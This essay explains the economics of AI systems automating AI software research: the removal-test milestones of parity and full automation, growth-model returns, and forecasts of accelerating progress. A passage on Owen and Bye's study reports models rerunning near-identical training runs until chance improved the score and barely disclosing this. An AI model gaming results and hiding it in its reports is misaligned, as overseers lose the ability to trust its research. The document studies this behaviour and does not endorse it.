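# Returns to AI software research near human level, and the time to its full automation

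## How AI research feeds back into AI progress

Software research improves artificial intelligence (AI) through algorithms, data, training methods and code, rather than through more or better chips. People used to do nearly all of it. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite company figures showing that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Because AI now helps do the research that improves it, AI progress may speed itself up. In the strongest version of this idea, called a software intelligence explosion, software improvements alone compress years of AI progress into months or less.

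*When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on an expert workshop held in July 2025, describes a split between observers who think fully automated AI research is on its way and others who see the use of AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

### What goes into software research

AI software research ranges from large ideas, such as a new way of training models, to small tweaks that make existing code run faster. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) defines software as more or less everything except the hardware: a model's architecture, the algorithm that trains it, the methods for obtaining good data, and the "scaffolding", the program around a model that lets it use a web browser or work alongside other models. Some of this research makes an existing ability cheaper, and some produces abilities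 that earlier systems lacked. The two overlap, because a company that learns to train models more cheaply can spend the savings on a larger and more capable model.

AI research has four main inputs. Human researchers choose what to try, write code and interpret results. AI labour is models doing the same sort of work, and it runs on inference compute, the computing power used to run models after training. Experiment compute is the computing power used to test ideas, because finding out whether a new method works requires training models with it, often at several sizes. Data includes text, expert demonstrations and the practice tasks on which models learn by trial and error.

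Outsiders know little about how companies divide their money among these inputs. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) gathered the public estimates in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Total staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. At OpenAI in 2024, about 90% of research compute went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model, and about 10% to final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the inference compute that companies devote to research, although the argument for self-accelerating progress is largely about growth in that input.

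Researchers also haven't settled how far one input can substitute for another. To keep its model simple, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats experiment compute as the only input to algorithmic progress, which is reasonable if compute rather than labour is the main bottleneck. Under that assumption, adding a million AI researchers would not speed up algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues instead combine human labour, AI labour and experiment compute into a single quantity of research effort. Data enters their model at a later step, where algorithms and training compute are turned into capabilities.

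### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. Suppose that in January a company needs 100 units of compute to train a model to a certain level, and that by December better data and a better training method cut this to 50. Efficiency has doubled. If the company also has 300 units to use in December, it can train a model as good as one that would have taken 600 units with January's methods. Those 600 units are its effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Effective compute has grown sixfold, threefold from chips and twofold from software.

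Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. By 2026, matching its skill at predicting text took about one seven-hundredth of the original training compute, an average efficiency gain of roughly 2.5-fold a year. That figure covers progress towards one old and modest target. For training as a whole, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The interval is wide partly because companies often keep their training compute secret. Public data is even scarcer for post-training, the later stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant or a reasoner.

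The multiplication in the example also assumes that a software improvement helps equally at every scale, but some help more at larger scales. Epoch AI describes experiments that compared a modern Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 computing operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas may therefore come from a few old ideas that help more as training runs grow, and that part of progress would slow if compute stopped growing.

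Better data probably accounts for much of the rest. One technique, distillation, trains a small model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. But because distillation needs a teacher, it reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities without by itself improving the best models. A company could therefore record a large efficiency gain and be no closer to a stronger system.

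### Three speed-ups

People who say that AI makes research "twice as fast" may mean any of three things, and the numbers can differ a lot.

The labour speed-up is the factor by which AI multiplies the work researchers get done, with experiment compute unchanged. With a labour speed-up of 3, AI helps as much as if every researcher did everything three times as fast. Having three times as many researchers would usually help less, because they duplicate one another's work and some problems can't be divided among more people. The software speed-up is the rate of software progress divided by its rate before AI contributed much. The overall speed-up is the same ratio for AI capability as a whole, which also depends on growth in compute.

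Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI systems, used a worked example to show how a large increase in code output can produce a much smaller speed-up in software progress. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model gives a labour speed-up of 8^0.5, or 2.83. Research also needs experiments, and faster coding does not make them run faster. Kwa uses rough weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, taken from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. With compute unchanged, software progress speeds up by a factor of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77.

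The last step depends on how much of AI's progress comes from software. If software efficiency and training compute each triple every year, software supplies half the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale, and a software speed-up of 1.77 yields an overall speed-up of about 1.4. If efficiency instead grows tenfold a year, the overall speed-up is about 1.5. On these assumptions, eight times the code makes progress about 40 or 50% faster. The eightfold figure may be too high, because Kwa notes that AI tends to write wordier code and that people now produce code they would never have bothered to write by hand.

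A company's overall progress can also speed up more with no change in its research, if its AI products earn enough to buy chips faster than before. This is why Anthropic's safety policy sets two conditions for its threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that capabilities must improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and that the cause must plausibly be AI doing research, not extra compute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses both conditions. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated Anthropic's progress at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times unsurprising, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

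### The loop, and why software closes it quickly

Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop. As AI systems get better and faster at research, they enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces still better AI systems. Software improvements can enlarge this workforce by reducing the compute each model needs, so that the same chips can run more copies, or by making each copy a better researcher.

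The automated workforce could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10^13 tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the two gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. Chan and colleagues allow for a factor of ten either way. But the estimate assumes that expert-level systems will need about as much computation to run as today's models. Forethought points out that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people. Later efficiency gains would reduce the computation needed, but the feedback loop would start with a much smaller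 effective workforce.

Technologies have helped to improve themselves before, as when better chips run better tools for designing chips. AI may differ in how much of the research it can do itself. As AI systems take over more research tasks, each software advance speeds up more of the process that leads to the next one.

Hardware improvements also feed back into AI progress, but slowly, because new chips have to be manufactured and new data centres built before anyone can use them, which typically takes years. By contrast, a company can use an improved model in its own research almost immediately. Revenue from AI also pays for more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their fuller model, but expect it to run more slowly than the software loop. The software loop has delays too, because the longest training runs take three months or more, although companies can improve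 an existing model in the meantime through further post-training.

### From Good to Davidson

The classic statement of the argument is from the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design better machines than itself, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues object to the word "unquestionably" because each improvement might be harder to find than the last, and the difficulty could grow faster than the designer improves.

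In 1995, Charles Jones published a growth model that gave economists a precise way to state that objection. In the model, new ideas depend on the amount of research labour and the stock of existing ideas. Existing ideas can help by giving researchers better knowledge and tools, or hinder because the easy discoveries have already been made. If they do not help enough, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth, and steady growth requires an ever larger research effort.

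In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found this pattern in fields from agriculture to semiconductors and drug development, where maintaining the same rate of progress took substantially more research over time. The finding is the main empirical reason to doubt a software intelligence explosion, but it does not rule one out, because better seeds or drugs do not produce more researchers, as better AI software could. According to Chan and colleagues, the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold, whereas after full automation even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply the AI workforce by as much within months or years. But Bloom and colleagues measured research effort in dollars, so their figures include growing spending on equipment. A software feedback loop would have to rely on labour alone, with compute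 fixed, and the returns to labour alone are lower.

Work on AI combined these ideas. In 2017, Philippe Aghion and colleagues derived the conditions under which automation could make economic growth accelerate or even explode. In 2023, Tom Davidson published an early formal model, centred on compute, of how fast AI would move from partial to full automation. Davidson and Daniel Eth then isolated the role of software in the 2025 Forethought paper by asking what would happen if the stock of hardware stopped growing once AI could do all AI research.

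### Returns, duration and pace

How AI research would feed back into AI progress depends on the returns to software research, the time from parity to full automation, and the pace of progress between the two. *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) defines parity as the first point at which removing the AIs would slow research more than removing all the humans, and full automation as the point at which removing the technical staff would slow it by less than 25%.

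In a toy model from Forethought, the returns to research determine whether AI progress speeds up or slows down. AI researchers improve their own efficiency on fixed hardware, so each doubling of efficiency doubles the number that can run. The first doubling takes two months. If each further doubling requires 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the doubled workforce finishes the second in 1.5 months, and the third takes just over one. If each requires three times as much work, the second takes three months and the third takes 4.5, so progress slows.

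Suppose that AI at parity needs five such doublings before it can take over the work that people still do. That takes about 6 months at the favourable rate and about 26 months at the unfavourable rate. The real gap would probably be longer in both cases, because the toy model has no humans in it, and before full automation the tasks that only people can do delay the rest.

The length of the transition to full automation also affects the returns to research at the end of it. A long transition uses up easy improvements while human bottlenecks still weaken the feedback loop, so by the time AI can work alone, returns may have fallen below the level at which progress accelerates. A short transition leaves more of those improvements for the fully automated workforce. But hardware also grows during the transition. Cunningham et al. cite a finding by You et al. that the total stock of AI chips grows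 about 3.3-fold a year, so a two-year transition would also bring roughly ten times the hardware.

A fast pace does not show that the returns are high. Cunningham and colleagues calculated in September 2026 that the feedback was strengthening but still too weak to keep progress accelerating with human labour and compute held fixed. Progress can also be very fast while it is slowing down. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the first doubling after full automation takes a month and each later one takes 35% longer than the last, yet software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

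## What counts as parity with human researchers, and what counts as full automation

The time from parity to full automation depends on what the two terms mean. Cotra, a researcher at METR, defines both by how far a field's output would fall if all the people, or all the machines, were removed from it.

Removing all the people from farming would always have cut output by 100%, because tractors and combine harvesters do not plant or harvest anything by themselves. Removing the machines would probably cut yields by well over 90%. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because people and machines are complements, meaning that each makes the other more productive.

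Adequacy is Cotra's term for the first point at which machines can make any progress alone. In April 2026 Cotra thought that AI research had probably not reached it, and that a company with only AI agents would stop making progress within weeks, though tens of thousands of agents writing bad code might still advance the field a little over several years. Parity comes next, when losing the AIs would slow research more than losing the people. The last milestone is supremacy, when removing the people would raise output. Chess has already reached supremacy, since a human partner adds cost but no strength to a chess computer. Full automation, a loss of less than 25% without the technical staff, normally falls between parity and supremacy. Cotra calls the 25% figure "pretty arbitrary".

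### The removal test in numbers

Suppose a company's people and AIs together make software progress at a rate of 1. The people alone would make progress at a rate of 0.1, and the AIs alone at 0.3.

| Milestone | What the AIs alone must exceed | Passed at 0.3? |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | 0 | Yes |
| Parity | 0.1, the rate of the people alone | Yes |
| Full automation | 0.75, three quarters of the joint rate | No |
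| Supremacy | 1, the joint rate | No |

Removing the AIs would cut progress by 90% and removing the people would cut it by 70%, so the AIs have passed parity. The AIs alone are three times as productive as the people alone. But a company that dismissed its researchers would still lose most of its progress, so it is well short of full automation. The two groups working separately would produce 40% of current progress, and the other 60% comes from their working together.

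Parity depends only on what people and AIs can each do alone, whereas full automation also depends on what they can do together. Full automation can therefore become more distant as AI becomes more useful to researchers. Suppose joint progress is 1 and the AIs alone manage 0.3, so removing the people loses 70% of progress. If the researchers learn to direct their AIs well enough to double joint progress to 2, while the AIs alone still manage 0.3, the loss rises to 85%.

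For a similar reason, a large speed-up does not establish parity. Cotra inferred in November 2026 that AI was giving Anthropic's researchers a labour speed-up of very roughly tenfold. In Cotra's simple model, software progress varies with the square root of labour, so the researchers without AI would progress at about a third of the current pace. Parity would require AIs to sustain that same pace without the researchers, and we cannot tell from the speed-up whether they could.

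The gap between the milestones would be small if AIs could replace people equally well at everything. If an hour of AI work is interchangeable with an hour of human work, and progress is proportional to the total, AIs reach parity when they do as much work as people. They reach full automation when they do three times as much, because people then supply only a quarter of the total. That takes fewer than two doublings of the AI workforce. With the weight of 0.55 that Kwa gave to labour, about 1.5 times as much work is enough. If labour's weight were below about 0.4, interchangeable AIs would pass the 25% test before they reached parity, because losing either workforce at parity would slow progress by less than 25%. The gap would be long only if people stayed much better at some part of research and AIs couldn't compensate by doing more of everything else.

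### Choosing experiments and carrying them out

That part is most likely choosing what to work on, often called research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, the research supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, divide software research into selecting experiments and implementing them. They expect implementation to be easier to automate, because coding data is plentiful and checking whether code works is easier than checking whether an experiment was worth running.

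An AI that is good at implementing experiments but bad at choosing them can pass parity and then stay short of full automation for a long time. For example, a company might have enough compute for 100 experiments a month. Its researchers, writing all the code themselves, can set up only 10, and one in five of the experiments they choose leads to an improvement. AIs can set up all 100, but only one in 20 of the experiments they choose leads to an improvement. The people alone find two improvements a month and the AIs alone find five, but when the people choose and the AIs implement, they find 20.

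The AIs in this company have already reached parity with human researchers, yet removing the people would reduce research progress by 75%. Faster coding would not help, because compute limits the number of experiments. To reach full automation, the AIs would have to be about three times as good at choosing which experiments to run.

A few people might be able to choose all 100 experiments. The company could then dismiss nearly everyone else with almost no loss of progress, but losing those few would still cut its progress by three quarters. Its research would be almost entirely automated as measured by payroll, but far from automated by Cotra's definition.

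In practice, choosing and implementing may be harder to separate. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong baseline. They compared the results with SDPO, a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the recent paper describing it. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain after an adjustment for slower training, apparently by copying older methods. These results suggest a shortage of ideas, but newer models that had probably memorised the SDPO paper also failed to match it, so carrying out a known idea was difficult too.

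The two original models also reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups disclosed this barely or not at all. Owen and Bye concluded that a person would have to check all of such a model's research. The result comes from a single target method, which is a small sample, but it suggests that a company without people would lose human checking of its research as well as human choices about it.

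### Rival endpoints

Other forecasters have defined full automation differently. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) points out that the term could mean replacing each researcher with one slightly better AI or with a million much better ones. For its own definition, it assumes that each researcher is replaced by 30 AIs that are equally capable but think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900.

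If people and AIs were interchangeable, this would be far past the 25% threshold. The AI workforce would have to double about eight more times to grow from three to 900 times the size of the human workforce. But those doublings might take no time if the company already had enough computing power to run that many copies.

AI 2027 has two relevant milestones. Kokotajlo and Lifland define a superhuman coder as an AI that a company could run on 5% of its compute, with 30 times as many copies as the company has researchers, and with each copy finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for the whole research job, compared with the company's best researcher. The factor of 30 for speed measures how fast the AI finishes tasks, whereas Forethought's measures how fast it thinks. An AI that thinks 30 times as fast may finish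 work less than 30 times as fast if it has to wait for experiments.

Forethought considers its own system less capable than the superhuman AI researcher, because the best researcher is worth much more than 30 average ones. It considers the system probably closer to the superhuman coder. But Kokotajlo and Lifland expect elite scientists to go on directing teams of superhuman coders, so removing the people could still slow research a lot, whereas Forethought's system replaces those scientists by definition. Two systems of similar overall ability could therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold for full automation.

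The AI 2027 team's later *AI Futures Model* (2025) dropped the requirement for 30 times the speed and 30 times the copies. Its Automated Coder is an AI that, using 5% of a company's compute, would be as productive alone as the company's human coders would be without AI. The post describes this as full automation of coding, but in Cotra's terms it is parity for coding, because human coders could still add a lot to what the AIs produce. The model's superhuman AI researcher must also match the research taste of a staff whose members are all as skilled as the company's top researcher.

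Cunningham and colleagues use the term "R&D automatability" for the point at which AI can autonomously make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost. This too is closer to parity than to full automation, because it compares AIs alone with people alone. Under the cost condition, AIs that matched the researchers' output at ten times the cost would reach parity without making research automatable. If the AIs and people in the worked example cost the same, research there would already be automatable, although dismissing the staff would be a mistake. Cunningham and colleagues add that companies might still employ people after research becomes automatable, because new technology spreads slowly or regulation requires it.

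METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses another endpoint, and its model does not treat research taste and software engineering as separate skills. If the 99% is a share of tasks, it does not translate directly into the loss from removing people. If AIs could not do the last 1% of tasks at all, and research depended on those tasks, removing the people would stop research entirely.

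AI systems may also be able to do research without having authority over it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) regards the handoff of research as complete when AI agents develop their successors with no human direction, execution, review or authorisation. It finds that decision-making is the part companies have handed over least. A company that passed Cotra's threshold but kept people in charge of approving large training runs and releases would not have completed the handoff. A company could also complete the handoff and progress more slowly than before, since the paper sets no minimum pace.

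### Hard cases for the removal test

Compilers translate the code that programmers write into instructions that a chip can run. AI research would nearly stop without them, but no one thinks that compilers do research. They fail the test for parity only because removing the people would stop research completely. If removing compilers slowed research by 99% and removing people slowed it by 100%, the difference would be too small to measure. The slowdown from removing a tool is therefore poor evidence of what the tool can do alone. Before comparing the two slowdowns, one should establish adequacy by showing that AIs can keep research moving without people for a substantial period.

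As with compilers, the loss also depends on how much time the company has to recover. Programmers who lost their compilers would start writing new ones. A company that lost its AIs could use the freed computing power for experiments and hire more people. One that lost its researchers could spend their salaries on compute and rebuild its systems around AI agents. Reorganisation would reduce both losses, though not necessarily by the same amount.

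A test that is too short would also be misleading. If the researchers left tomorrow, AI agents could carry on with experiments that people had already planned, and training runs under way could still yield better models months later, so progress might seem to continue normally until the plans ran out. AIs might also do well for a while on parts of research that suit them but have limited room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. A kernel running at 50% of the possible efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. A fair comparison would give both versions of the company the same budget and time to prepare, and would last long enough for the choice of research directions to affect the results.

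The people who remain at a highly automated company may also spend much of their time reviewing work and approving decisions. Without their checks, measured progress could speed up at first, and the company would then appear to have reached supremacy, even if those checks had been preventing expensive mistakes.

The tests also differ in which people they compare the AIs with. The *AI Futures Model* judges an AI as if it were placed in a present-day company, so the standard stays fixed. Cotra's test involves the people the company employs at the time, so its standard can move. Hiring raises that standard, and dependence on AI may lower it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that researchers with less hands-on involvement could lose their detailed understanding of the systems they work on. Suppose that AIs alone manage 0.3 and people alone manage 0.4.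 If the people's skills decline until they manage only 0.2, the AIs pass parity without improving.

A fixed standard avoids this problem, but an AI that matches today's researchers on today's problems may not keep up the pace once the easier discoveries have been made. The fixed standard is useful for comparing AI systems across several years, but the people and problems of the time matter more for predicting how fast a company will progress after parity.

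### Why the endpoint changes the forecast so much

Cotra notes that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing its definition can easily double or triple their median forecast. Suppose a company's AIs alone could now manage 2.5% of the pace they reach together with its people, and the people alone could manage 10%. If the AIs' figure doubles every six months and the people's stays the same, parity arrives after 12 months and full automation after about 29, nearly two and a half times as long.

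The ratio is large mainly because parity is near. If parity were 20 years away, the same 17-month gap would lengthen the forecast by only about 7%. As the milestones get closer, forecasters who agree about the technology can appear to disagree more, only because they have different endpoints in mind.

The exact threshold for full automation matters less in this example, because allowing a loss of 50% instead of 25% would bring the date forward by only three and a half months. But that assumes steady doubling to the end. If AIs reached 60% of the joint pace and then stalled for years because people remained better at choosing problems, the 50% threshold would be met years before the 25% one.

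### What could show that a milestone has passed

No company is likely to dismiss all its researchers to test for full automation. The closest practical substitute would be to assign similar projects at random to people alone, AIs alone and mixed teams, with equal compute. This would yield all three numbers in the worked example, at the scale of a project. Chan and colleagues include randomised comparisons of people and AIs among the measures they want companies to adopt. Such trials would be better at ruling out full automation than at confirming it. A project team gets its goals, code and many of its ideas from the rest of the company, so AIs could succeed at every project in the trial and still fail if they had to run all the research.

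Chan and colleagues also recommend tracking the number of researchers, how they spend their time, and the share of research spending that goes to capital. If a company's technical staff halved and software progress continued at the same pace, with no unusual growth in compute, that would be strong evidence that the company needed people less. A stable headcount would be harder to interpret, because companies may keep people for oversight or to comply with the law. In that case, changes in how researchers spend their time could help. If they write almost no code and spend their days choosing and checking experiments, the next tests of AI should cover those activities.

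Lists of tasks give more detail. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks the work of a leading AI company into over sixty tasks and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement. An average of these ratings would not show what would happen without people, since one essential task with a low rating could hold up all the others. The list could also miss progress that does not resemble human research. For example, AIs might never need to write a memo summarising their results if they have other ways of sharing them. The removal test avoids that problem because it measures progress regardless of how AIs achieve it.

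Scores on realistic work also need careful interpretation. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded AI on tasks that the research group Epoch AI does regularly, by the standards it expects of its own staff. The best models scored 65% on average. A report that meets two thirds of the requirements may be useless until a person finishes it, or may need only an hour's work, so the score doesn't show how much output the group would lose if AI replaced its staff.

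AIs could easily reach adequacy without anyone noticing because, as Cotra points out, no company would hand its research to AIs that could only just keep it going. Parity should have larger effects, but outsiders may have trouble seeing those too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. Much of the best evidence is inside the companies, which have commercial reasons to keep it there. When METR assessed the acceleration of research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

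## The returns to software research and the threshold for acceleration

When a company fully automates its software research, each improvement in its software enlarges its research workforce. Progress speeds up only if this growth outpaces the rising difficulty of finding the next improvement. Most economic models of this process compare the two effects using the same equation, which is derived from Charles Jones's 1995 growth model.

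### The law of motion

The equation gives the speed of software progress at any moment:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the level of software, and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises. If A doubles, the company gets twice as much out of the same chips, for example by running twice as many copies of a model. E is research effort, the amount of work that human and AI researchers are doing at a given time.

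The exponent λ (lambda) measures the gains from more simultaneous effort. Doubling E multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make it only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of their work overlaps.

The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the proportional growth rate:

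(1/A) × dA/dt = E^λ / A^β

With constant effort, each doubling of software divides the growth rate by 2^β. Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling takes six months. The second takes a year and the third two years. The researchers still make the same absolute gain each month, but it is a shrinking fraction of what they already have. If β is above 1, even the absolute gains shrink. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

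Effort has to grow for software to keep growing at a steady rate. The growth rate stays constant if E^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β, which takes β/λ doublings of effort for each doubling of software. Equivalently, software doubles λ/β times each time effort doubles, and this ratio, λ/β, is r, the returns to software research.

Researchers can therefore estimate r before full automation arrives. Cunningham and colleagues show that, under steady growth, r equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If effort doubles every year and algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, r is 1.5. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes this inference from historical growth rates as conventional, and discusses a further parameter for limits on parallel research.

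### The threshold under full automation

While people do the research, effort grows because companies hire more researchers. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, effort depends on the software. In the supplement to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan and colleagues consider two ways effort could depend on it. In the first, every improvement reduces the compute needed to run an AI researcher. If each copy needs half as much compute, the company can run twice as many copies, so E is proportional to A.

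In the second, every improvement reduces the compute needed for training, and the company uses the savings to train a more capable model, which gives it better researchers rather than more of them. Assuming the effective number of researchers rises in line with training efficiency, E is again proportional to A. Chan and colleagues call this assumption "potentially questionable" because effort could grow faster or slower than software efficiency.

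Writing E = kA, where k is a constant, and substituting it into the growth equation gives:

(1/A) × dA/dt = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate now rises with A if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is above 1. If r is exactly 1, software grows exponentially at a constant rate. If r is below 1, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

The threshold for acceleration is r = 1 because steady growth needs 1/r doublings of effort for each doubling of software, and full automation supplies one. If r is 1.5, steady growth needs only two thirds of a doubling, so the extra effort speeds progress up. If r is 0.5, it needs two doublings, so progress slows down.

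Forethought's toy model is the special case where λ is 1. At its favourable rate, each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, which corresponds to an r of about 1.7. At its unfavourable rate, each doubling takes three times as much work as the last, which corresponds to an r of about 0.63.

Under the equation, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends only on which of λ and β is larger, but how quickly its pace changes depends on the difference between them. Two fields with the same r can therefore accelerate at very different rates.

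Papers in this literature define r differently. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) derives the same condition but uses r for the whole exponent on A, 1 + λ − β. The threshold is still 1, but the values differ. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, λ/β is 1.2 and Ord's r is 1.05.

### A worked example

Chan and colleagues set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, the averages of other researchers' central estimates from past data on three areas of AI research. This makes r about 1.39. The difference between λ and β is 0.39, so each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how long training efficiency takes to double through software improvements alone.

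For comparison, suppose λ is 0.7 and β is 1, so r is 0.7. Each doubling then takes 2^0.3 times as long as the one before, or about 23% longer. In the table, the first doubling takes the same time in both cases.

| Software level, relative to the start | Months taken if r is about 1.39 | Months taken if r is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 8 times | 10.6 | 16.9 |
| 64 times | 15.2 | 48 |
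| 512 times | 17.3 | 107 |

In the first case, software progress is ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings, which take about 17 months. In the second case, software has improved about eightfold after 17 months, and its growth rate has fallen by nearly half.

A λ of 1.40 is hard to take literally, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, and Ord and Tadepalli both define λ as at most 1. If λ is 1 and r stays at 1.39, the tenfold increase in pace takes about 23 months instead of 17. If λ is 0.3, the median that Forethought uses after allowing for the need for experiment compute, the increase takes six years and requires software to improve almost a trillionfold. Software might well reach its limits before then.

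We therefore can't determine how sharp an acceleration would be from an estimate of r alone. Growth rates from a period of steady progress let us estimate the ratio of λ to β but not their separate values, and the difference between 17 months and six years depends on those separate values.

### Infinite progress after 19 months

In the first case, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings take a finite amount of time. The total is 4.5 months divided by (1 − 0.76), or about 19 months. According to the formula, software becomes infinitely good at the end of that time.

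Long before that point, the formula implies faster progress than any company could achieve. The pace reaches 100 times its starting value about six days before the end. Software would then be doubling every day and a half, but a single training run can take months.

Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects one to happen, and takes it as a sign that some factor the model omits must become dominant first. The model could still be useful until then, because so many doublings fall within a few months that even a short period of good fit could cover a very large range of capabilities.

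The singularity also depends on the form of the equation. Ord shows that if the speed of progress were proportional to A × log(A) instead of a power of A, growth would keep accelerating without becoming infinite in finite time. The same is true if each trip around the feedback loop takes at least some minimum time. Infinite progress is impossible, as sceptics point out, but that does not rule out accelerating progress.

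The impossibility does mean that r cannot stay above 1 forever. Chan and colleagues expect computational and physical limits to push it below 1 eventually, but don't know how much progress is possible before then. They also note that economists have tested equations of this kind against growth of a few per cent a year, far slower than anything in the example.

Forethought builds the decline into its model by subtracting a fixed amount from r at each doubling, so that r reaches zero when software can improve no further. With its median assumptions, r starts at 1.2 and that limit is 44 doublings away. After about seven doublings, when software is roughly 160 times as good as at the start, r drops to 1 and progress begins to slow, although most of the doublings are still to come. Forethought warns that r might fall faster or more slowly.

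Acceleration could also stop well short of any general ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "growth spurts" for cases where the condition for acceleration holds for a while and then lapses. Suppose that training a model involves two necessary processes, each using half the compute, and that AI is good at improving only one of them. Progress on that process might accelerate dramatically, but even if it came to need no compute at all, total efficiency would only double, because the other process would still use as much compute as before.

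The threshold is therefore a local condition. If r is above 1 today, a little more software progress will make the next doubling faster. The number of later doublings that will also be faster depends on how r changes.

### The jump in speed when AI labour arrives

Progress may become much faster as soon as full automation arrives, whatever the value of r, because the company might suddenly be able to run far more AI researchers than it ever had human ones. In the equation, this raises k and leaves λ and β unchanged. The higher k multiplies the growth rate by the same factor at every level of software.

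Forethought estimates this initial speed-up at 2 to 32 times the 2020–2024 pace of software progress, with a median of 8. In its model, doubling the initial pace halves the time that everything afterwards takes, but doesn't affect whether the pace then rises or falls.

The example from Chan and colleagues leaves out the jump and begins at roughly the recent pace. If we add an eightfold jump, the further tenfold increase takes about two months instead of 17. When r is 0.7, the same jump lets software improve 512-fold in about 13 months instead of nine years. Although returns in this case are too low for acceleration, with the jump it stays ahead of the original accelerating example for almost 18 months.

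At Forethought's median values, the pace of progress jumps eightfold at once, then rises by only about another 15% before r drops to 1. Because progress is nearly steady for a long stretch after the jump, anyone observing such a company would struggle to tell from the pace alone which side of the threshold it was on.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, distinguishes speed from self-amplification using a different kind of model, one with a delay between an improvement and its effect on later research. In this model, more money, compute or human effort speeds up progress without moving the threshold. A system that has only just crossed the threshold may also speed up too slowly for anyone to notice. Burtsev concludes that detecting self-amplification would require measuring the strength of the feedback and the growth in difficulty over several generations of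 AI.

### Returns to labour and returns to all inputs

The derivation counts only labour as effort, but estimates like those of Bloom and colleagues also count spending on equipment. Estimates made in these two ways can fall on opposite sides of 1.

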